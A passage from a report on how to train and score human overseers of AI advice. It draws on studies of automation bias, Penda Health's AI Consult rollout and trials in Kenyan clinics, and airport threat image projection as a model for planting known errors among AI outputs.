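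The cadets also judged before seeing the AI's advice, as did 28 pathology experts in Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues' *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). The experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, which is another reason for employers to be careful with quotas.

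This 7% does not mean that the pathologists were more resistant than the dermatologists, who abandoned right answers in only 23 of their 736 decisions (3%). The rate looks much higher when it covers only the cases where the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right. An employer comparing the rates from two courses should check that both cover the same kind of cases.

None of these studies compared people who judged first with people who saw the advice immediately, so they can't show how much judging first helps. It would also remove much of the time the AI saves, because overseers would have to do each case themselves before reviewing the AI's version. Losing that time matters less during training. A trainee's first answer would also help a coach tell whether the trainee missed the error or deferred to the AI.

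Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested an extra step after the first judgement, in which people read a language model's arguments for both possible answers to a question. They gave 192 people difficult two-answer questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was right on three of the four questions that each person saw. After making their own guess, half of the participants read the arguments. Everyone then questioned the model freely, having received advice on how to cross-examine it.

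People who read both arguments ended with 73% of their answers right, compared with 69% for those who did not, but the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done at least as well by always agreeing with it. The arguments seemed to help on questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. The arguments also made people's stated confidence less accurate. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone gives and the actual outcome (lower is better), was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them.

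Cross-examining the model sometimes worked. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model was wrong at first. In 40 of them, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the person didn't have to detect anything. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people could research the model's answers online, and they became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

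### More suspicion or better judgement

Reading both arguments generally made people move less towards the model's answer. The researchers had predicted that people would also get better at moving towards right answers and away from wrong ones, but found no significant evidence of this. The arguments may simply have made people more cautious.

Psychologists use d′ (pronounced "d-prime") to measure how well someone tells correct outputs from wrong ones, separately from how cautious they are. They convert the hit rate and the false alarm rate to positions on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, and subtract the second from the first: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate). Someone who rejects outputs at random has a d′ of zero, however many they reject.

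The table compares the overseer from the first section, before and after the course that made them suspicious, with the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). In that experiment, 75% of the AI's advice was correct. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so their false alarm rate was about 28% (20.8 ÷ 75) and their hit rate was about 39% (9.7 ÷ 25).

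| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer before the course (invented) | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
| Overseer after the course (invented) | 80% | 30% | 1.37 |
| Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 39% | 28% | 0.31 |

The invented course made the overseer slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong, although it would look like a success if only the hit rate were reported. The real participants could barely tell right advice from wrong. The researchers gave some of them more detailed displays of the AI's advice, which changed how often they followed it but not how well they could tell whether it was right.

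Attitudes to AI have a similar effect on caution. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but also rejected more correct figures. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but four of the seven figures that counted were wrong. In a workplace where only 5% of outputs are wrong, the extra false alarms could easily outweigh the extra catches, so recruiting sceptics might not improve accuracy.

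In the same experiment, when people had to supply the right figure after rejecting the AI's, they rejected fewer figures, including fewer wrong ones. A test that makes rejecting a figure more work than approving it can therefore lower the hit rate of people who are able to see the error. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants did not noticeably improve performance.

### What to teach the first tier

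Warnings and general AI courses are the easiest preparation to pass down a cascade, because a trainer can deliver them from slides, but the evidence that they protect against wrong advice is the weakest. General courses may still be useful, since an overseer needs to know what a language model is and what it tends to get wrong. However, an employer shouldn't treat completing one as evidence that someone can catch errors.

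Practice on known errors has the best experimental support, although the experiments are old and had small samples. The Berlin results suggest that a first-tier course should include both wrong recommendations and problems the AI failed to flag, with feedback soon after each set. Most cases should be correct outputs, so that learners also find out when they are too suspicious. Asking learners for their judgement before showing them the AI's answer is a reasonable addition, though no experiment described here shows that it works by itself.

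As with the cases for coaches, the experts would have to supply and explain the answers, so that learners got sound feedback even if their own trainer had missed the error. Learners would still need help applying that feedback to new cases. The Kenyan clinics in the next section provided something closer to this help when they coached staff to respond to an AI assistant.

An employer could fill the gap left by the Pakistani trials fairly cheaply by training a randomly chosen half of its new overseers first, testing everyone on the same mix of correct and wrong outputs, and then training the rest. If each person judged ten wrong outputs, about 20 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of wrong outputs caught, assuming that skill varies only moderately between people. If the employer repeated the test a few months later, before training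 the second half, it could also see whether the benefit had survived a long run of correct outputs.

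## Kenyan clinics that coached staff to respond to an AI assistant

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, gave half of its clinicians an AI assistant in 2025 and later coached them to act on its warnings. After the coaching began, these clinicians left serious warnings unresolved in about 20% of visits, compared with about 40% for colleagues who could not see the warnings. The coaching probably helped staff follow the AI's advice more often. Whether they also learned to refuse bad advice is unknown, because Penda's score counted every unresolved warning against the clinician, even if the warning was wrong.

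### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. As the officer types up a visit, the assistant, AI Consult, sends the notes without the patient's name to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. AI Consult then shows one of three colours. Green means the model found no problem, and yellow marks a moderate concern that the officer can open or ignore. Red marks a possible danger and opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the record or leave it unchanged.

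In a case described in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert from the AI assistant suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the assistant's advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

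AI Consult checks the clinician's work, which reverses the usual arrangement. But the clinician still oversees the AI's advice, because they have to decide whether each alert is right.

### The first month

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports a study of the rollout in 15 of the clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to see the alerts. For the others, AI Consult ran in the background and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study covered 106 clinicians and nearly 40,000 visits.

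Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with at least one part of the record, such as the diagnosis or treatment, marked red. When a clinician fixes a problem, AI Consult checks the record again and the red usually disappears.

In February, clinicians had only their initial training. At the start of the month, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so being able to see the alerts made almost no difference. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not know how important the alerts were.

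Some obstacles had nothing to do with training. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that AI Consult had become slow because so many people were using it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes late, when the patient might already have gone to collect medicine. An infant with a fever and low oxygen died during this month after AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The clinician may never have seen them, because AI Consult did not yet display red alerts reliably.

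Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. They also changed the model's instructions so that it stopped recommending tests the clinics did not offer.

### Champions, coaching and rankings

From March, Penda gave clinicians much more support. It chose a high-performing colleague at each clinic as a peer champion, who explained the tool's strengths and limits and gave weekly feedback. Managers offered individual coaching, and coaches encouraged clinicians to write their notes while there was still time to change the patient's care. At training sessions, clinical leaders discussed real visits in which someone had acted on a red alert and the patient had received better care.

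Penda also sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and showed them which tenth of their peers they ranked in. Many were surprised by their position. The best clinicians and clinics received public recognition.

| Share of visits | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, at the start | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, after coaching began | 20% | 40% |
| First check was red, at the start | 45% | 45–50% |
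| First check was red, at the end | 35% | 45–50% |

The last two rows suggest that clinicians also learned to avoid some problems before any alert appeared.

Unlike the researchers in the South African schools, Penda did not randomise the coaching. All clinicians who could see the alerts became eligible for coaching at about the time the software improved, and by then they had also had a month's practice. The comparison with the hidden-alert group therefore measures the combined effect of coaching, better software and practice. Penda could have isolated the effect of coaching by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians who saw alerts.

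The improvement also didn't reach some of the clinicians who most needed it. A clinician at the top tenth of the ranking went from leaving 20% of visits in red to none. Near the bottom tenth, the rate rose again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally disengaged. Being ranked may discourage someone who is always near the bottom, even if it motivates someone in the middle.

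### Whether care improved

To find out whether patients received better care, 108 doctors reviewed records from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. The table shows how much less often the reviewers found errors in the group with alerts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17%* | 32%* |
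| Choosing tests | 14%* | 10%* |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16%* |
| Treatment | 4% | 13%* |

Three of the four effects were larger after the coaching began, so the coaching may have helped. But by a rough calculation from the published margins of error, chance could easily explain every change except the one in history-taking.

Errors also remained very common. The published figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without alerts and 49% with them. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* warns that the unusually high error rate without alerts and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions in errors.

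The doctors judged only the written record. By the end of the study, a typical note in the group with alerts was about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better note-taking. When GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated the same kind of records, it found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with the 13% found by the doctors. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write records that satisfy a language model. However, the doctors often disagreed with one another, which could have made a real improvement look smaller.

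The median visit also took longer with alerts, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the reviewing doctors and helped write the paper, and most of the other authors worked for Penda, so neither organisation was neutral.

### What the score rewarded

One clinician complained that AI Consult showed red for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. If the injection was the right choice, keeping it worsened the clinician's score, while switching to tablets might have improved the score and harmed the patient.

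The score also gave no credit for finding a problem that AI Consult had missed. The reviewing doctors' ratings show how often this could matter.

| Share of records with an error | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Red was a useful warning for diagnosis and treatment, but the doctors found no serious error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red, and found one in a fifth of those left in green. For tests, the colour did not predict errors. A clinician would therefore have had a perfect score by clearing every red alert and trusting every green tick, but would still have made many mistakes.

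Penda had reasonable grounds for rewarding compliance. Its staff had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, and when most advice is sound, following more of it will help more patients than it harms. The obvious problem in February was that clinicians ignored the alerts. In the group with hidden alerts, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which AI Consult had recorded several warnings to examine the heart and lungs more closely.

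Clinicians ranked on clearing alerts had little reason to practise rejecting them, so they might keep following the alerts even if a new model or a software fault made them less reliable. Their decisions could then get worse without their scores falling.

### What clinicians did with harmful advice

An earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to press a button to use, provides some evidence on bad advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024, and attributes the rise to repeated training, peer support and improvements to the tool. Clinicians gave a thumbs up to 99.5% of the responses they rated. The study did not examine whether they relied on the tool too much.

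For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 of these visits from July to September 2024. In 115 (7.8%), the doctors judged that the AI had made an actively harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate medicine. They rated 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor.

| What the clinician did | Visits with harmful advice |
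|---|---|
| Adopted it fully | 25 (22%) |
| Adopted it partly | 42 (37%) |
| Did not act on it | 48 (42%) |

The harmful advice appeared at least partly in 58% of the final records, but clinicians followed only about 22% of the beneficial advice. Taken literally, these figures give a hit rate (harmful advice rejected) of 42% and a false alarm rate (beneficial advice rejected) of about 78%, which is worse than rejecting advice at random. All the clinicians had heard when they were introduced to the tool that it could make errors.

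But the two percentages are not really comparable. A later check found that in most of the major cases the AI had left something out, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing would then count as having adopted harmful advice but ignored beneficial advice. Clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all visits, so this way of counting could explain much of the gap. One reviewer also contributed 10 of the 37 major ratings. The review is good evidence that harmful advice reached patients' records, but weaker evidence that clinicians preferred it. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

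Penda's own quality team had audited 100 responses from the same version and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two teams must have used different standards or reviewed different kinds of response; the larger review covered only the tool's longest answers. Any score that rewards refusing bad advice therefore requires reviewers to agree on which advice is bad.

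### The randomised trial

A separate trial of the newer version of AI Consult began days after the 2025 rollout ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis.

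| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The difference was not significant. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the true effect could lie anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. Michigan Public reported the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in failures, although the raw number of failures was slightly higher with the AI.

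Doctors reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with AI Consult. Better decisions may have helped some patients without producing a measurable change, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that detecting a realistic benefit would take about 139,000 patients.

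The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it did not test Penda's coaching. Some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult during the earlier rollout, and anything they remembered from it would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

Doctors also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 918 as safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The doctors thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28% of cases. Because most of the advice was sound, most of the unjustified responses were presumably failures to follow it fully. Clinicians without Penda's extra coaching therefore still seem to have erred mainly by doing too little, the fault that Penda's score was designed to correct.

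### Peer champions as a short cascade

Penda's champions were the single link in its training cascade between the clinical leaders and the champions' colleagues. Their job was much more clearly defined than that of the "internal ambassadors" in the European list of AI training practices. Korom and colleagues do not describe how Penda trained the champions, how many hours they spent coaching, whether anyone tested them, or what made a champion "high-performing". If Penda chose people with low left-in-red rates, it may have picked those who were best at following the AI, including some who rarely questioned it.

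In most cascades, a trainer who misunderstands the goal can pass on a weaker version of it. The score kept Penda's champions from doing this because software calculated it the same way for every clinician. The score also gave Penda the repeated checks against a fixed standard that the retention model requires.

However, staff were judged by the AI's own ratings. A champion could see that a colleague had left a visit in red, but neither of them could learn from the score whether the alert deserved to be followed. If the model regularly gave bad advice about one disease, every clinic would receive the same wrong feedback and the champions would help to enforce it. Penda did review reports of possible harm to patients, and found none caused by the AI's advice during the rollout. This independent check is useful, but it depends on someone noticing and reporting harm.

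### A score for both kinds of decision

A better score would be based on human judgments of the right answer. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at two Nigerian clinics where health workers wrote a care plan and could then revise it after seeing a language model's feedback. Doctors at the clinics assessed both versions without knowing which was which, so researchers could tell whether a revision improved the plan without relying on the model's judgment. Penda already stored its clinicians' notes, the AI's responses and the final records, so its experts could have judged a sample in a similar way.

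The simplest score would be the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. The table applies it to four invented clinicians, who each receive the trial's 918 sound and 42 unsound alerts. It assumes that an alert stays red only if the clinician rejects it.

| Clinician | Left in red | Hit rate | False alarm rate | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Judges carefully | 7% | 60% | 5% | 55 |
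| Is suspicious | 32% | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Under Penda's measure, someone who accepts everything would rank first. The new score gives that person zero, the same as someone who rejects everything. It is also easier to explain to a busy clinician than d′, which has no finite value when either rate is 0% or 100%.

The new score still overrates the suspicious clinician, who catches about eight more wrong alerts than the careful one but rejects about 230 more sound ones. An employer should therefore show people both rates and decide how much each type of mistake matters. Missing a warning about a child's heart is worse than rejecting a suggestion to add detail to the notes.

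Clinicians would not see enough wrong alerts in ordinary work for each person to be scored fairly. A typical clinician with alerts had 395 visits during the 11-week rollout. If 45% of those visits started in red and 4.2% of those alerts were wrong, the clinician would see only seven or eight wrong alerts. Penda could instead build a practice set from old records, which would also avoid showing false warnings during the care of real patients. The set should include records that AI Consult had marked green despite a serious error, and clinicians should get a separate score for finding those errors.

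Champions could use the same records in their weekly coaching. They could discuss a visit in which a colleague rightly followed a red alert alongside one in which a colleague rightly rejected an alert, and ask what in each patient's notes justified the decision.

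## Airport X-ray screeners tested with planted images

Penda's clinicians probably saw too few wrong alerts in ordinary work for each to be scored fairly. The problem is worse for airport screeners, who inspect X-rays of passengers' bags, because hardly any passengers carry bombs or guns. Many airports therefore plant images of weapons in the X-rays of real bags and record whether each screener finds them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport during four years of normal work.

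### How threat image projection works

The method, threat image projection, uses a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. The European airport had about 1,000 images for each of its two types of X-ray machine, showing every object from four angles. Software occasionally merges one of these images into a real bag's X-ray at a random position. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, puts the share of bags with a planted threat at about 1–4%.

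A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had planted one. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the planted image, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. Otherwise, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives. The software also shows screeners immediately when they have missed a planted threat. It records every hit and miss, which gives each screener a hit rate over several months.

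Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate on the planted images must take extra training and pass an image test before they resume work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. When they reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening phone game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared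 more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Experience does not seem to remove the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and screeners. It also found that people were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations in willingness to report, though this may be an overestimate because the smaller studies reported the largest shifts.

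Reluctance to reject things can by itself cause many misses. The overseer in the first section, with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, had a d′ of 1.53. If the same person became more hesitant to reject anything, so that their false alarm rate fell to 5% while their d′ stayed the same, their hit rate would fall to about 46%. Training them to recognise errors better would not address the hesitation.

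Human overseers of AI are likely to face the same problem, because nearly everything they review is correct. Even if 5% of outputs are wrong, each type of error will be rarer. If one wrong output in 50 cites an invented source, an overseer will see one on average once in 1,000 outputs, which is rarer than the 0.15% in the phone game. Most of this research tested people searching images, so the effect may be larger or smaller for someone checking written claims.

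Overseers could also drift in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people included more borderline cases in it. An overseer who judges without feedback whether summaries are misleading might similarly begin to reject harmless simplifications as the AI improves and misleading summaries become rarer.

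### Whether practice carries over to new threats

International rules require initial and regular training for screeners. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need computer-based practice to reach and keep a high standard. However, practice on one set of weapons may not help much with others. In a laboratory study described in innovations-report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*, 16 young adults practised finding knives in X-rays of baggage. They became more efficient, but the improvement did not carry over when the researchers changed the size of the knives.

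More varied practice may carry over better. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* describes six experiments by Chen and colleagues in which novices looked for fractures in X-rays of the pelvis. After each wrong answer, the computer marked where the fracture was. Novices who practised on more images did better on new ones. After several hundred attempts, the best five were right about 90% of the time, similar to qualified radiologists. But novices could do better than chance before any training, so these fractures were probably easier to spot than most medical problems.

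Another approach is to teach people what harmless items look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted item and then searched simulated baggage. They searched effectively without having been taught the threats. This training is useful when nobody can predict the next threat, and the next AI model's errors are often just as hard to predict. An overseer who knows exactly what a correct benefits decision contains might notice a kind of mistake that no trainer had seen.

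All these experiments trained novices, so they can't show how much regular practice adds for working screeners.

### Whether planted threats keep people alert

Planting threats makes them less rare, which might reduce the prevalence effect as well as measure it. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained security officers five sets of bags. Weapons were rare in all but the fourth set. The officers found a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement continued into the fifth, when weapons were rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in other experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, but these bursts also increased false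 alarms.

Spreading the planted targets through the work, as airports do, may avoid that drawback. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. Adding planted letters with feedback raised the share of other targets that students found, from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment, without a detectable rise in false alarms.

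The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both a T and an O but the researchers always planted the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but did not search more of the screen. An employer who planted only wrong figures in AI reports might therefore get overseers who check figures more carefully but miss just as many unsupported conclusions. Reichenbach, Bahner and their colleagues in Berlin found a similar limit when they exposed students to an automated aid's failures during training.

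Whether feedback helps or hinders depends on when people receive it. Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect in studies where people learned the result of every decision, probably because most of this feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common. An employer would therefore do better to give overseers feedback on planted errors than on every correct output they approve.

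A second reviewer may work just as well as planted images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve the detection of breast cancer over having two people check each scan. But adding a second reviewer is not enough by itself to measure each person's hit rate, because nobody knows what both reviewers missed.

### What a screener's score is worth

Random placement makes some planted threats much harder to find than others, so a screener's score depends partly on luck. Buser and colleagues measured the scores' reliability, the share of the variation that comes from real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for comparing groups and 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as ordering someone to retrain.

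| Reliability | Planted images needed, average over four years | Planted images needed, last six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 214 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 481 | 728 |

The average screener saw 345 planted images in six months, usually enough for a reliability of 0.8. But by the end of the study, 82% of screeners had not seen the 324 images needed for that reliability, and none had seen 728. The number needed had increased because scores had risen towards the maximum, which made it harder to tell good screeners from very good ones.

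The data are not enough to tell whether the rise came from better skills or from familiarity with the image library. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. If the software chose evenly from the rest, an average screener would see each image about once every three years, but each object, from one angle or another, more than once a year.

The best check on the score is a covert test, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through security. Screeners at the European airport found 79% of the items in 1,184 covert tests, which was lower than their rate for planted images. Screeners with higher scores on planted images did better in the covert tests. By a rough calculation from the published model, a screener scoring one standard deviation above average would find about 85% of the items instead of 79%. Scores on planted images therefore reflect some real detection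 ability, but a screener who scores 90% would probably find fewer than 90% of real weapons.

American results look far worse. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that screeners failed to stop 95% of dangerous items in an internal test by the Department of Homeland Security in 2015. Covert tests can also cover pat-downs and hand searches, so that figure may not describe X-ray inspection alone. Hit rates also depend heavily on the difficulty of the test, so an employer can learn little from one without knowing how hard the errors were to find. At one of the European airport's checkpoints, the model implies that an average screener would find a gun in about 82% of the easiest tests but only 35% of the hardest.

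Critics object that planted images can look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them, and they judged 34% unrealistic in some way. Some showed a bomb passing through the solid heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse, an unlikely hiding place. These faults affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

The faults seem to help screeners only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 other screeners on the same images. Threats at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but without this clue the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

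A more serious weakness is that the European airport's system did not measure false alarms, so a screener who rejected every bag would have had a perfect score. The system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of the rejected bags contained something that broke the rules, such as a large bottle of liquid. Airports can measure false alarms by inserting complete images of bags, some with a threat and some known to be harmless, instead of projecting weapons onto images of passengers' bags.

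A low score may also reflect working conditions. European rules limit continuous X-ray inspection to 20 minutes, although *Why stop after 20 minutes?* found no decline in performance over an hour of simulated work. In a four-month airport study, Buser found that hit rates fell during longer sessions only when screeners had to inspect many images a minute. If overseers start missing planted errors, their employer should therefore check the overseers' quotas before retraining them.

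### How many planted errors one overseer needs

The overseer in the earlier example caught 12 of 20 planted errors. If they reviewed 50 AI outputs a day, one of them containing a planted error, and kept catching 60% of these errors, the estimate of their true hit rate would become more precise only slowly, as the table shows. This assumes that the errors are equally hard to catch.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% range for the true hit rate | Time needed |
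|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39–78% | 4 weeks |
| 50 | 30 | 46–72% | 10 weeks |
| 100 | 60 | 50–69% | 20 weeks |
| 200 | 120 | 53–67% | 40 weeks |

After four weeks, the employer could not tell whether this person was barely better than the untrained overseers in the earlier example, who caught 30% of errors, or more than twice as good. Waiting 40 weeks would give a much better answer, but the AI system might have changed several times by then, and the score would mix its old errors with its new ones.

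Group scores become useful much sooner than individual scores. Suppose 20 overseers learned from the same trainer and each reviewed work containing 20 planted errors. If they caught 60% of the 400 errors, the group's true hit rate would probably be between about 55% and 65%, or in a somewhat wider range because people differ. An employer could compare trainers, or tiers of a cascade, within a month, provided it gave every group errors of similar difficulty.

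### Planting errors among AI outputs

Researchers have planted AI errors in experiments, including those with the Pakistani doctors and the greenhouse gas figures, but each experiment lasted one session. Airports plant images of threats in screeners' routine work for years, so screeners can't prepare for the test as Norway's therapists could for their recorded sessions.

The main danger of planting errors is that one could affect a real decision. At an airport the planted gun exists only on the screen, but a planted refusal of a benefit claim could reach the claimant if the overseer approved it. The safest method would be to plant copies of old, settled cases and have software stop any decision on them from leaving the review system.

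Using whole cases would also solve two of the airports' problems. The employer could use errors the AI system had made, which would look more realistic than invented ones. It could also measure false alarms by including cases that experts had confirmed as correct. At one hour of expert time per case, as in the earlier estimate for a certification test, a library of 1,000 cases would take 1,000 hours. Replacing 10% of the library a year would be far too slow for AI.

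Overseers should expect real errors as well as planted ones. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it planted nothing. Similarly, an overseer who rejects a report and learns that it wasn't a test could wrongly assume that the report is sound, so someone should still investigate it. An employer could also run covert tests by submitting a false document through the normal channels to see whether the AI accepts it and whether the overseer notices.
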